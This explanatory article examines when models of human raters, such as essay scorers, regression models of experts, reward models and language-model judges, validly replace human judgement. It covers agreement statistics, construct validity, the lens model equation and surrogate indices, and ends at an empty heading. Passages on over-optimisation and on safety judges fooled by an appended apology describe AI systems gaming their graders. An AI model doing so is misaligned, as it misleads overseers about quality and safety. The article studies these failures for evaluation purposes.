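# Models of human raters as substitutes for human judgement: when they are valid

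## What it means for a model to replace a human rater

A rater is a person who scores, ranks or labels things according to some standard, such as a teacher marking essays or a doctor judging how ill a patient is. A rater model is any model whose output is used in place of such a rating. People have built them for about a century. Early ones copied the judgements of corn experts, essay-scoring programs followed in the 1960s, and language models now rate the answers of other language models. Rater models are attractive because human raters are slow, expensive and inconsistent, but a model may reproduce the ratings without measuring what the raters were judging.

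*Discovering the Predictive Power of Five Baseline Writing Competences* (Kumar, Fraser and Boulanger, 2017) modelled teachers' scores for 723 narrative essays by American tenth-graders. Two teachers graded each essay and a third settled disagreements, which gave every essay a resolved score between 10 and 60. The paper fitted a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each measured feature by a weight and adds up the results, to those scores. The features were spelling accuracy, grammatical accuracy, lexical diversity, connectivity and semantic similarity. The formula accounted for 57% of the variation in the scores. It predicted the exact score for 10% of the essays and came within two points for 49%.

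Whether a school could now do without one of the teachers depends on several things that are easily confused. Agreement is how closely the formula's scores match the teachers'. Reliability is how consistent repeated ratings of the same essay are, whether by one teacher or several. The construct is the quality the marks are meant to measure, here writing skill. An outcome is a later or independent fact that the marks ought to predict, such as how the student does in next year's English course. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion or decision based on it. The school should care most about validity, which is also the hardest to quantify.

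### Measuring agreement

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant difference between the scores doesn't affect it, so a model that marks every essay one point lower than the teacher does still correlates perfectly with the teacher.

Cohen's kappa measures how often two scorers give exactly the same score, corrected for chance. It takes the share of essays on which they agree, subtracts the share on which they would agree if each assigned their usual mix of scores at random, and divides the difference by the largest possible margin over chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. The correction matters because, as *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) notes, an uneven spread of scores can distort the raw share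 of exact matches.

Quadratic weighted kappa, the standard statistic in essay scoring, also takes into account how far apart the scores are. Each disagreement gets a penalty equal to the square of its size, so a three-point gap gets nine times the penalty of a one-point gap. The statistic is 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance).

In the invented example below, a teacher has given six essays the scores 2, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale.

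| Model | Its scores | Exact matches | Correlation | Cohen's kappa | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point too strict | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0% | 1.00 | −0.24 | 0.64 |
| One small miss | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 83% | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| One large miss | 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 2 | 83% | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Gives everyone a 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 50% | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Cohen's kappa is nearly the same for the small miss and the large one, while weighted kappa differs widely between them. The model that gives everyone a 4 matches half the teacher's scores, but its scores carry no information about how the students differ.

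*Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) approximates quadratic weighted kappa as the correlation multiplied by a factor that falls below 1 when the two sets of scores differ in mean or spread. For the tenth-grade essays, the correlation was 0.76 and the weighted kappa was 0.73. A gap of about that size is expected because regression predictions cluster towards the middle of the scale.

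### One rater, many raters, the construct, the outcome

Uto reports that the two teachers' scores on the same essays agreed with a weighted kappa of only 0.63. So a formula with five features matched the resolved score better than the two teachers matched each other.

Uto treats each teacher's score as the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average the essay would get from very many comparable raters. The error covers fatigue, carelessness and misreading. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true score. If that share is 64% for each of two teachers, their scores will correlate at 0.64, since both sets contain error. A model that predicted the true score perfectly would correlate with either teacher's scores at 0.80, the square root of 0.64, because only the teacher's scores would contain error.

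Attali and Burstein (2006) described e-rater, a scorer that the Educational Testing Service had used since 1999, in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*. They called it theoretically impossible to push agreement beyond human rates. Under Uto's assumptions, that claim is wrong. *Automated essay scoring using efficient transformer-based language models* (2021) even sets the goal that a good model should agree with the resolved score more closely than the two raters agree with each other.

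A true score in this sense is still only an average opinion. If teachers share a bias, averaging more of their scores won't remove it, and a model of the average will have the same bias. Uto notes this limitation of the calculation, which assumes that raters' errors are independent.

A model can agree closely with human raters without measuring the construct they are judging. According to Attali and Burstein, a common finding is that a program that uses only essay length agrees with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. Length works as a proxy for writing skill because good writers tend to write more in a timed test, but only as long as students write in the ordinary way.

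*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert tracked their predictions closely, but the model had only a small correlation with the actual yield. Both the experts and the model put too much weight on the length of the ear.

Armstrong also describes a similar example from psychiatry, a 1984 study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated at 0.49 with how suspicious the patient seemed, but actual assaults in the week after admission correlated with suspiciousness at −0.03. The more faithfully a model reproduced these psychiatrists' judgements, the more weight it would have given to suspiciousness, even though that cue was useless for predicting assaults.

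### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the familiar way to validate a test, which was to correlate it with a criterion, another measure accepted as the standard. It calls this predictive validity if the criterion is measured later and concurrent validity if it is measured at about the same time. An agreement study, which compares a model's ratings with human ratings, is a case of concurrent validation with the human rating as the criterion.

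The criterion may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. If a test result conflicts with that rating, it is far from obvious which is wrong. For cases where no single criterion is good enough, they proposed construct validation, which means working out what the construct implies and then checking many of those implications. A measure of anxiety should correlate with other signs of anxiety, differ between diagnostic groups in the expected order, and be unrelated to things like social class.

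People can come to trust a test more than the criterion first used to validate it. Early intelligence tests were accepted because they agreed with teachers' judgements of their pupils. Cronbach and Meehl observe that by the 1950s, a psychologist who saw a high test score and three complaining teachers would ask what had distorted the teachers' view. The same could happen with rater models, so low agreement with people does not by itself show that a model is bad, but anyone defending such a model needs substantial evidence of other kinds.

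Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning and use of scores, not of the test itself. The two main threats he named are construct underrepresentation, where the measure leaves out part of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, where something unrelated to the construct affects the score. The regression on tenth-grade essays underrepresents the construct because none of its five features captures strength of argument or attention to an audience. A scorer that counts words has both problems severely.

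Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned this into a procedure. The evaluator lists the inferences that lead from the score to the decision, then collects evidence on those that look weakest. For an essay, the inferences might run from the formula's score to the score a panel of teachers would give, from that score to the student's writing skill, and from skill to placement in a remedial class. Studies of agreement between the formula and human raters provide evidence about only the first of these inferences.

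How strong the links must be depends on the decision. Kumar and colleagues tested their formula as a way to flag essays that had earned 65% or less. It caught 92% of them, but 29% of the essays it flagged were false alarms, a result they judged less than optimal. A teacher who rereads every flagged essay could probably accept that error rate, but a school that failed students based on the formula alone could not.

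### Four ways to build a rater model

A regression on coded cues needs only a table of cases. A doctor looks at data on 50 patients and predicts how each will fare, and an analyst regresses the predictions on the data. The result has the form

Y′ = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ

where the Xs are cues such as age or a test result, and Y′ is the doctor's prediction. What later happened to the patients appears nowhere in the equation. The technique goes by the name of judgmental bootstrapping, from the idea that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps, and has nothing to do with the resampling method that statisticians call the bootstrap. Armstrong advises modelling at least five experts, keeping the cues few, and using more than 100 cases if they are real ones.

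Essay-scoring programs apply much the same idea to features they extract from text. The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein describe takes a weighted average of ten features, including rates of grammatical error, the presence of a thesis and supporting points, and average word length, then rescales the result to the mean and spread of a human rater's scores. The weights can come from a regression on human scores, but experts can also set them by hand, apparently with little loss of accuracy. Earlier researchers said that such programs measure "proxes", or approximations, in place of "trins", the intrinsic qualities that a reader responds to. Newer scorers are neural networks that learn their own features from scored essays, which makes the proxes harder to inspect.

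To build a reward model, developers ask raters to pick the better of two answers to the same question. They then train a neural network to score answers so that the preferred ones tend to score higher. In the usual version, the difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. The developers can then train a second model, such as a chatbot, to produce answers that score well. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) describe reward models as proxies for the designer's intended objective. They also note that the preferences sometimes come from another AI model, in which case the reward model is one step further removed from human raters.

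People often make a language-model judge by writing an instruction for a general-purpose language model, without fitting it to ratings. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) instructs the model to give a whole number from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Another instructs it to choose the better of two responses. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists common additions to such prompts, including a reference answer, worked examples and a detailed rubric. The underlying model has learned from a great deal of human writing, and usually from human preferences too, but the judge has not been fitted to any particular panel's scores. Its agreement with a given group of raters therefore has to be measured afterwards, and may change with the wording of the prompt.

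### Three uses

When a decision concerns a single item, such as a student's grade or a patient's referral, each error affects a particular person. Schools and testing companies have often kept a person involved in rating for this reason, and the Graduate Management Admission Test used e-rater as a second rater alongside a human. For such decisions, it matters which items the model gets wrong as well as how many. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) points out that the usual alignment studies reveal little about whether people and language-model judges find the same items difficult.

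Other users only want an average, or a comparison between groups. A model that rates single items poorly may still do this well, because errors that vary randomly from item to item cancel out. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters and language-model judges scored 300 samples of chatbot behaviour on five traits. Across individual samples, the correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness, even though the samples were chosen to widen the range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. Agreement was substantially better when ratings were averaged for each of the 25 chatbots.

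Systematic errors do not cancel when scores are averaged, so if a judge is half a point too severe, every average is half a point too low. A comparison between two schools is still valid if the judge is equally severe on both, but not if it is harsher on the kind of essay that one school teaches. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) objects that language-model judges are replacing purpose-built essay scorers on the basis of agreement statistics alone, even though feedback and progress monitoring depend on severity, stability and halo, the tendency of one overall impression to influence the score for every trait.

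The remaining use is as a training target, which is the purpose of reward models. Training searches for high-scoring outputs, and it will find some that deserve their scores and others that exploit a flaw in the rater model, much as students might write longer essays after learning that a scoring program rewards length. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the score keeps rising after the quality it stands for begins to fall. The model's agreement with human raters on ordinary answers gives little warning of this, because the raters never saw the outputs that training will find.

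## Theory: when matching the raters means matching what they judge

If an essay-scoring model's marks correlate at 0.9 with those of a panel of teachers, and the teachers' marks correlate at 0.5 with the students' actual writing skill, the model's correlation with skill could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.83. Multiplying the two correlations gives 0.45, but that is only the midpoint of the range. Where a model falls in the range depends on things that an agreement study doesn't measure.

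### The bound on correlations

Write a for the correlation between model and raters, b for the correlation between raters and construct, and c for the correlation between model and construct. Then c must lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

To see why, we can split the model's score into the part that a linear regression on the teachers' marks predicts and a remainder, and split the students' skill the same way. The two predicted parts contribute ab to the correlation between model and skill. The remainders contribute r√((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), where r is the correlation between them and can be anything from −1 to 1. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the range for the correlation between model and skill is 0.45 ± √(0.19 × 0.75), or about 0.45 ± 0.38. This result requires only that all three correlations describe the same set of essays and that the scores vary.

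| Model with raters (a) | Raters with construct (b) | Possible range for model with construct (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.5 | −0.27 to 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.37 to 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 |

When a and b are both positive, c is guaranteed to be positive only if a² + b² is more than 1. A correlation of 0.7 with the raters, which many people would call good agreement, is not enough when b is 0.5, because the sum is only 0.74.

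The unknown r depends on why some students get a higher mark from the scorer than their teachers' marks would predict. If those students write better than their teachers thought, r is positive, and the scorer may measure skill much better than the teachers do. If they have merely written longer essays, r may be zero or negative. An agreement study can't distinguish these cases because it counts every departure from the teachers' marks as an error. The remainders correlate perfectly only at the ends of the range, and most real models probably fall well inside it. Finding out where a given model falls requires independent evidence about skill for at least a sample of the essays.

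### Replacing a judge with a regression

For judgmental bootstrapping, where the model is a regression fitted to a judge's own past judgements, theory gives a sharper answer. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens: the judge sees only cues and has to infer the outcome from them. In 1964 Hammond, Hursch and Todd worked out statistics for this picture, and in the same year Tucker gave the lens model equation. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out as follows. Fit two linear regressions to the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's judgements. Then

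rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

Here rₐ is the judge's achievement, the correlation between the judgements and the outcome. The other terms are:

- Rₑ, the predictability of the outcome: how closely it correlates with the best linear prediction from the cues.
- Rₛ, the judge's consistency: how closely the judgements correlate with the regression fitted to them.
- G, matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the judge gives the cues the right relative weights.
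- C, the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge makes good use of something the regressions miss, such as a cue that nobody recorded or a non-linear pattern.

The equation holds because the residuals of a least-squares regression don't correlate with the cues. The covariance of judgement and outcome is therefore the covariance of their predictions plus the covariance of their residuals. If judgement and outcome both have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have standard deviations of Rₛ and Rₑ, and the residuals √(1 − Rₛ²) and √(1 − Rₑ²), which gives the two terms. The formula behind the correlation bound is the special case with a single cue, the human rating.

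Replacing the judge with the regression sets Rₛ to 1. The second term disappears, and the model correlates with the outcome at G·Rₑ. So the model beats the judge when G·Rₑ(1 − Rₛ) is greater than the whole second term. For any judge who is less than perfectly consistent, that rearranges to

C < G × Rₑ/√(1 − Rₑ²) × √((1 − Rₛ)/(1 + Rₛ))

In words, the model wins unless the judge's extra insight outweighs the judge's inconsistency.

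C is usually too small for a judge to match the model's accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics for 259 judgement tasks, from 78 works written between 1954 and 2006. On average, G was 0.81, Rₑ 0.79 and Rₛ 0.80. A judge with those values would need a C of about 0.35 to match the model, but the average C was 0.05. The regressions correlated with the outcome at 0.64 on average, and the judges at 0.55. The 0.64 is probably a little too high, because it was calculated on the same cases used to fit the regressions, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only new cases can properly test such a model.

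Experts seem much closer to their models in accuracy than novices do. Experts' average C was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices. Putting the experts' averages into the equation gives about 0.50 for the model and 0.48 for the expert. This calculation is rough, because applying the equation to averages doesn't generally give the average result, but it suggests that experts often use information the regression lacks.

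Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that modelling improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and inferred that people can use such models blindly when they have no record of outcomes. But a model can improve on the judge and still be poor. If a judge has G = 0.4, Rₑ = 0.8, Rₛ = 0.7 and C = 0, the judge's achievement is 0.22 and the model's is 0.32, while a regression with the right weights would reach 0.80. The model removes the judge's random error but keeps the wrong weights. Cronbach and Gleser warned about this problem. A model fitted to a whole panel can do better, because weights peculiar to one member partly cancel out, but shared bias remains.

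The share of human error that a model can remove varies from task to task. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, asked 109 online workers to estimate the value of 25 used cars. When the workers saw only age and mileage, giving these the wrong weights produced an average error of $3,638, and inconsistency produced an average error of $1,530. These errors can offset each other, so they don't add up to the total of $3,542. A regression fitted to these workers' estimates would have eliminated the inconsistency but kept the larger error from the wrong weights.

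Neural essay scorers and reward models are nonlinear and take in the whole text, so they can learn some of what a linear regression leaves in C. They still learn the raters' typical response, including the biases they share. A language-model judge not fitted to the raters is in effect another judge, with its own weights and inconsistency, so the argument that a model tends to beat the judge it copies doesn't apply to it.

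### Noisy raters and true scores

Even a model that predicted the true score perfectly would disagree with individual raters, as Uto's calculation showed. Random error widens the spread of the ratings but adds nothing to their covariance with the model's scores, so in general

correlation with a single rating = correlation with the true score × √reliability

For a single rating with a reliability of 0.6, the perfect model would reach √0.6, which is only 0.77.

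By the same formula, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between two raters gives an estimate of the correlation with the true score. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that testing programmes commonly accept a scorer whose correlation or weighted kappa with human scores is at least 0.70. A correlation at this fixed pass mark implies a correlation of 0.90 with the true score when the raters' reliability is 0.6, but only 0.74 when it is 0.9.

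Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend a statistic that corrects for rater error and, unlike correlation, penalises scores that are uniformly too high or too low. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, is

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between model score and true score) ÷ (variance of true scores)

The measure is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than giving everyone the average mark. Nobody can observe a true score, but with two independent ratings of each essay, we can estimate the variance of the raters' errors as half the average squared difference between the two ratings.

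Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.4 is error, so their reliability is 0.6. A model with a mean squared error of 0.52 against single ratings accounts for 48% of the variance in those ratings. Of that 0.52, 0.4 is the raters' error, so the model's mean squared error against the true scores is 0.12. The true scores have a variance of 0.6, so the PRMSE is 1 − 0.12/0.6 = 0.80.

Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses with known true scores, 200 simulated raters and 25 simulated scoring systems. The same system seemed to account for between 43% and 71% of the variation in the average of two ratings, depending on how well the raters agreed with each other. Its PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, and the correct value was 0.80. Evaluators often try to allow for noisy raters by comparing human–machine agreement with human–human agreement. That worked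 poorly in the simulation, where some almost perfect systems ranked below mediocre ones that had been tested against different raters.

The correction requires a lot of data. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses rated twice, or perhaps 500 if the raters correlate above 0.65. When they used only 100 and the raters agreed poorly, some estimates were around 1.6, although the true value can't exceed 1. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), which applies the statistic to generative AI graders for schools, also notes that it needs more than one human score per answer.

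PRMSE has no agreed pass mark either, and similar values can have different consequences. Casabianca and colleagues altered the machine's scores on one item of an English test. Spreading the scores out reduced the PRMSE to 0.68, and raising them all reduced it to 0.66. On a shortened version of the test, the spread-out scores gave 98.7% of students the same proficiency level as human scoring would have, but the raised scores did so for only 92.2%.

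PRMSE also assumes that rater errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the item. If teachers generally over-reward long essays, the excess becomes part of the "true" score, and reproducing it raises a model's PRMSE. Casabianca and colleagues caution that machine scoring may fail to capture the construct even when it hardly changes students' final results. In the example with reliability 0.6, suppose that single ratings correlate at 0.5 with writing skill. The true score then correlates with skill at 0.5 ÷ 0.77, or 0.65. A model with a PRMSE of 1 would measure skill better than a single teacher, but matching the teachers more closely could not raise its correlation with skill above 0.65.

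A language model judge's reliability coefficient can depend more on the mix of answers it marks than on how accurately it marks them. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points. KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for an error-free answer key. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu argues that an evaluator who wants to learn about the judge itself needs correct labels or has to vary the judge, for example by rewording its instructions. Human reliability depends on the mix too. Two teachers whose reliability is 0.6 on a mixed class would have a lower reliability on a class of equally able writers.

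### Comparing two courses or two chatbots

A school may want to know which of two essay courses produces better writers, and a company may want to know which of two chatbots solves more of its customers' problems. Either could wait for the outcome or compare the model's average scores now. Medical researchers make a similar choice when they measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients survive. They call a measure that stands in for the outcome, such as tumour size, a surrogate.

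*Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, quotes the statistician Ross Prentice's 1989 definition, under which a surrogate is valid if a test of whether two treatments differ on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. His main condition, the Prentice criterion, is that the treatment carries no further information about the outcome once the surrogate is known. For example, suppose the surrogate is a model's essay score and the true outcome is how well students do in next year's English. If the criterion holds, students from course A and course B whose essays get a 4 will do equally well. If course B teaches students to pad their essays and the model rewards length, the criterion fails because a 4 from course B stands for less skill.

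Even when scores correlate strongly with an outcome, a change that raises scores can make the outcome worse. Suppose that each extra point from the scorer has been associated with 5 extra marks in next year's English, and that course B raises scores by 0.6 of a point more than course A. Course B's predicted advantage is 3 marks. But if course B makes room for its drills by dropping lessons on argument, and this loses its students 4 marks in a way the score doesn't reflect, they end up 1 mark worse off. Within each course, the students with higher scores may still be the better writers. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it, and later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac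 death.

Past records can also mislead when the surrogate and the outcome have a common cause. Conscientious students may write higher-scoring essays and also do well the following year for other reasons, in which case past records will exaggerate how much a course can improve later results by raising essay scores. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such a common cause can make the Prentice criterion fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

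A single score will rarely be an adequate surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several short-term measures using two datasets. For the chatbots, one would come from an experiment that randomly assigns customers to a chatbot and records the judge's scores and other early signs, such as whether the customer repeats a question. The other would contain older conversations with the same measures and a record of whether the problem was solved. The analyst uses the older conversations to predict the outcome from the measures. That prediction is the surrogate index, and the difference in its average between the two chatbots in the experiment estimates the difference in problems solved.

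The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Assignment to the treatments is random, at least after adjusting for known differences between the people.
- The measures together satisfy the Prentice criterion.
- The two data sets are comparable, so that the same measures imply the same expected outcome in both, and the older data cover every combination of measures that occurs in the experiment.

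Comparability is hard to satisfy for chatbots because a new chatbot may write answers unlike any in the older data, especially if its developers trained it to raise the judge's score. Comparability could also fail for essay courses if the earlier students wrote by hand and the new students use writing software.

Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with these two data sets alone. Testing them requires cases in which the treatment, the measures and the outcome were all recorded. In their example, an advertiser uses clicks to predict purchases. This works for informative advertisements, but clickbait raises clicks without raising purchases. Adding time spent on the website reduces the bias, and they argue that using several tests reduces the problem of teaching to the test in the same way. For rater models, this favours combining measures with different weaknesses,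 such as an essay scorer and an oral exam, since combining three language-model judges that all give long answers higher scores would add little.

Random error in the score also distorts the comparison. Suppose skill alone determines next year's marks, and the model's score is skill plus noise, with a reliability of 0.6. The slope from regressing marks on scores will be only 60% of the slope from regressing marks on skill. The difference between the courses on the index will then be 60% of the real difference, though the better course will still rank higher.

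Athey and colleagues used six quarters of data from a Californian job-training experiment to estimate its effect on employment over nine years, and came close to the measured effect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked 200 experiments at Netflix and found that an index based on 14 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion as 63 days of direct measurement about 95% of the time. However, the index caught only 65% to 79% of the changes that direct measurement would have supported launching. Both tests were fairly easy because they relied largely on early readings of the outcome itself, whereas a model's rating of an essay is much further removed from how the student will write next year.

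A score that has worked for one comparison may fail for the next. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* makes this point about medical markers, which can meet the criteria for one treatment but not for another. The company can check a rater model cheaply in at least one case, when the outcome of interest is how people would rate the answers. It can collect human ratings for a sample of answers from each chatbot and see whether answers with equal model scores get equal human ratings, regardless of which chatbot wrote them.

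### Untested assumptions about language-model judges

In the NeurIPS position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have adopted language-model judges faster than they have validated them. They reviewed widely cited papers to see why people use such judges, and found four recurring assumptions: that the judges can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money. They then assessed these assumptions using measurement theory, which social scientists use to validate measures of abstract concepts. It distinguishes several kinds of validity, including convergent validity (agreement with other measures of the same concept), discriminant validity (not picking up other concepts) and predictive validity. They acknowledge that their review was not exhaustive, and an untested assumption may still be true.

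The evidence for using the judges as stand-ins is mostly their correlations with human ratings. The correlation bound shows that these correlations establish little if the ratings themselves are doubtful, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that they often are. Their example is SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries, whose annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later papers had language models rate single summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or choose the more fluent of two, and often changed or omitted the definition of fluency. It is hard to know which construct a correlation between these scores and the original ratings reflects. Random rater error also attenuates a correlation, but Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which uncertain human labels made the correlation look too high. Without repeated human ratings, nobody can tell whether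 a reported correlation is too high or too low.

The lens model equation helps in assessing whether the judges are capable evaluators, because it separates consistency from matching. Some of the weaknesses that Chehbouni and colleagues list are forms of inconsistency, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. Users can remove much of this by running the judge in both orders and averaging the scores. Other weaknesses are failures of matching. Judges replace the stated criteria with their own interpretation, confuse fluency with relevance, and favour long answers, and averaging more runs of the same judge won't correct any of these. Most research has examined consistency, so matching, the harder problem, remains open. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits that altered the construct and found that a consistent judge can still miss changes that matter. Judges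 also produce plausible explanations of their scores, but the studies that Chehbouni and colleagues reviewed hadn't checked whether those explanations were faithful.

Scaling up usually means using judges throughout the development of other models, to produce training data, give feedback and compare the results. The surrogate conditions apply directly to those comparisons. Judges tend to favour answers from models in their own family, so two chatbots with equal scores may differ in quality, which violates the Prentice criterion. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite studies of safety judges, in which adding an apology to a harmful answer could make a judge classify it as harmless. In one study, small changes to the outputs led judges to misclassify up to 100% of the harmful ones. A chatbot that had learned to apologise would therefore get better safety scores from such a judge without being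 any safer.

Chehbouni and colleagues accept that language-model judges are generally cheaper than people, but object that the usual accounting leaves out lost income for crowdworkers, energy and water use, and the social biases that judges may spread. None of the four results covers those harms. However, PRMSE requires two people to rate about a thousand responses, and the surrogate index requires someone to collect records of outcomes. A price per rating omits both expenses.

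## Regression models of experts compared with recorded outcomes

The lens model equation implies that a regression fitted to an expert's judgements should predict outcomes more accurately than the expert does, unless insight that the regression misses improves the expert's accuracy more than inconsistency reduces it. Testing this requires cases with recorded outcomes, but people mostly want such models for situations where none have been recorded.

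### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the classic test, used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. All the patients had a clear diagnosis of either neurosis or psychosis (a loss of contact with reality). Each had a profile of 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each one on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

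Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. He then correlated both the ratings and the regressions' predictions with the diagnoses. He also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each profile, treating them as a panel, and modelled the average in the same way.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best linear prediction from the 11 scores | 0.46 |
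| Formula that adds three scores and subtracts two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model | 0.16 |
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

All of these correlations are modest, partly because the diagnosis has only two values while the ratings follow a bell curve. Even a perfect ranking of the patients would reach a correlation of only about 0.8. The models were more accurate than 25 of the 29 psychologists, and for the other four, the models' correlations were at most 0.01 lower.

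Goldberg also fitted the models to some of the profiles and tested them on the rest. Models fitted to half the profiles still beat 86% of the psychologists on the other half. Models fitted to 123 profiles beat 79% of them and models fitted to 86 profiles beat 72%, and the average gain fell only from 0.03 to 0.02. The number of cases mattered more in a sample of 200 patients from a single setting, where the psychologists had been most accurate. Models fitted to all 200 beat every psychologist, by 0.05 on average, while models fitted to 33 beat only 62% of them, by 0.01.

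The results also differed between the seven sources of patients. The typical model was ahead in five, and its advantage ranged from −0.07 to 0.10. Goldberg marks three of the samples as uncontaminated, which usually means that whoever made the diagnosis had not seen the test results. The models had no consistent advantage in those three, where the differences were 0.02, 0.10 and −0.07, and the 0.10 came from only 42 patients.

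### Why modelling didn't help the panel

For the typical psychologist, Goldberg's pooled values were 0.68 for matching (G), 0.46 for the predictability of the diagnosis (Rₑ), 0.77 for consistency (Rₛ) and 0.08 for insight that the regressions missed (C). The lens model equation then gives

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 ≈ 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29

which matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding. The model's correlation is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Perfect consistency adds 0.072 to the psychologist's score, and giving up the second term costs 0.046, so the model gains about 0.03.

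The panel's consistency was 0.89, because the psychologists made their careless errors on different profiles and averaging cancelled most of them. Modelling the panel could therefore raise accuracy by only 0.036. Averaging had also raised C to 0.13, because any valid pattern the psychologists shared stood out more clearly. Leaving C out of the model lowered accuracy by 0.052, so the model did slightly worse than the panel. The panel needed a C of only about 0.09 to match its model, whereas a typical psychologist needed about 0.13 and had 0.08.

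Averaging the psychologists' ratings improved on the typical psychologist by 0.07, while modelling individual psychologists improved on it by only 0.03, so a panel is the better choice when every member can rate every case. Goldberg suggested modelling the panel as a compromise that requires less rating. In his data, this model did 0.02 worse than the panel but 0.05 better than the typical psychologist. Developers who fit a model to pooled ratings should therefore compare it with the pooled ratings as well as with single raters, since a single rater is much easier to beat.

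Neither method did much to correct wrong weights. Even for the average of 29 psychologists, G was only 0.72, which is why the model of that average reached 0.33 when the same 11 scores, with the right weights, could have reached 0.46.

Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best psychologist without using the diagnoses, but didn't find a reliable one. Consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Psychologists who agreed closely with the panel had models about as accurate as the panel's, while those who agreed less had models that were either much better or much worse. Choosing raters by their agreement with the panel would therefore have excluded both the best and the worst models in this group.

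### Random weights

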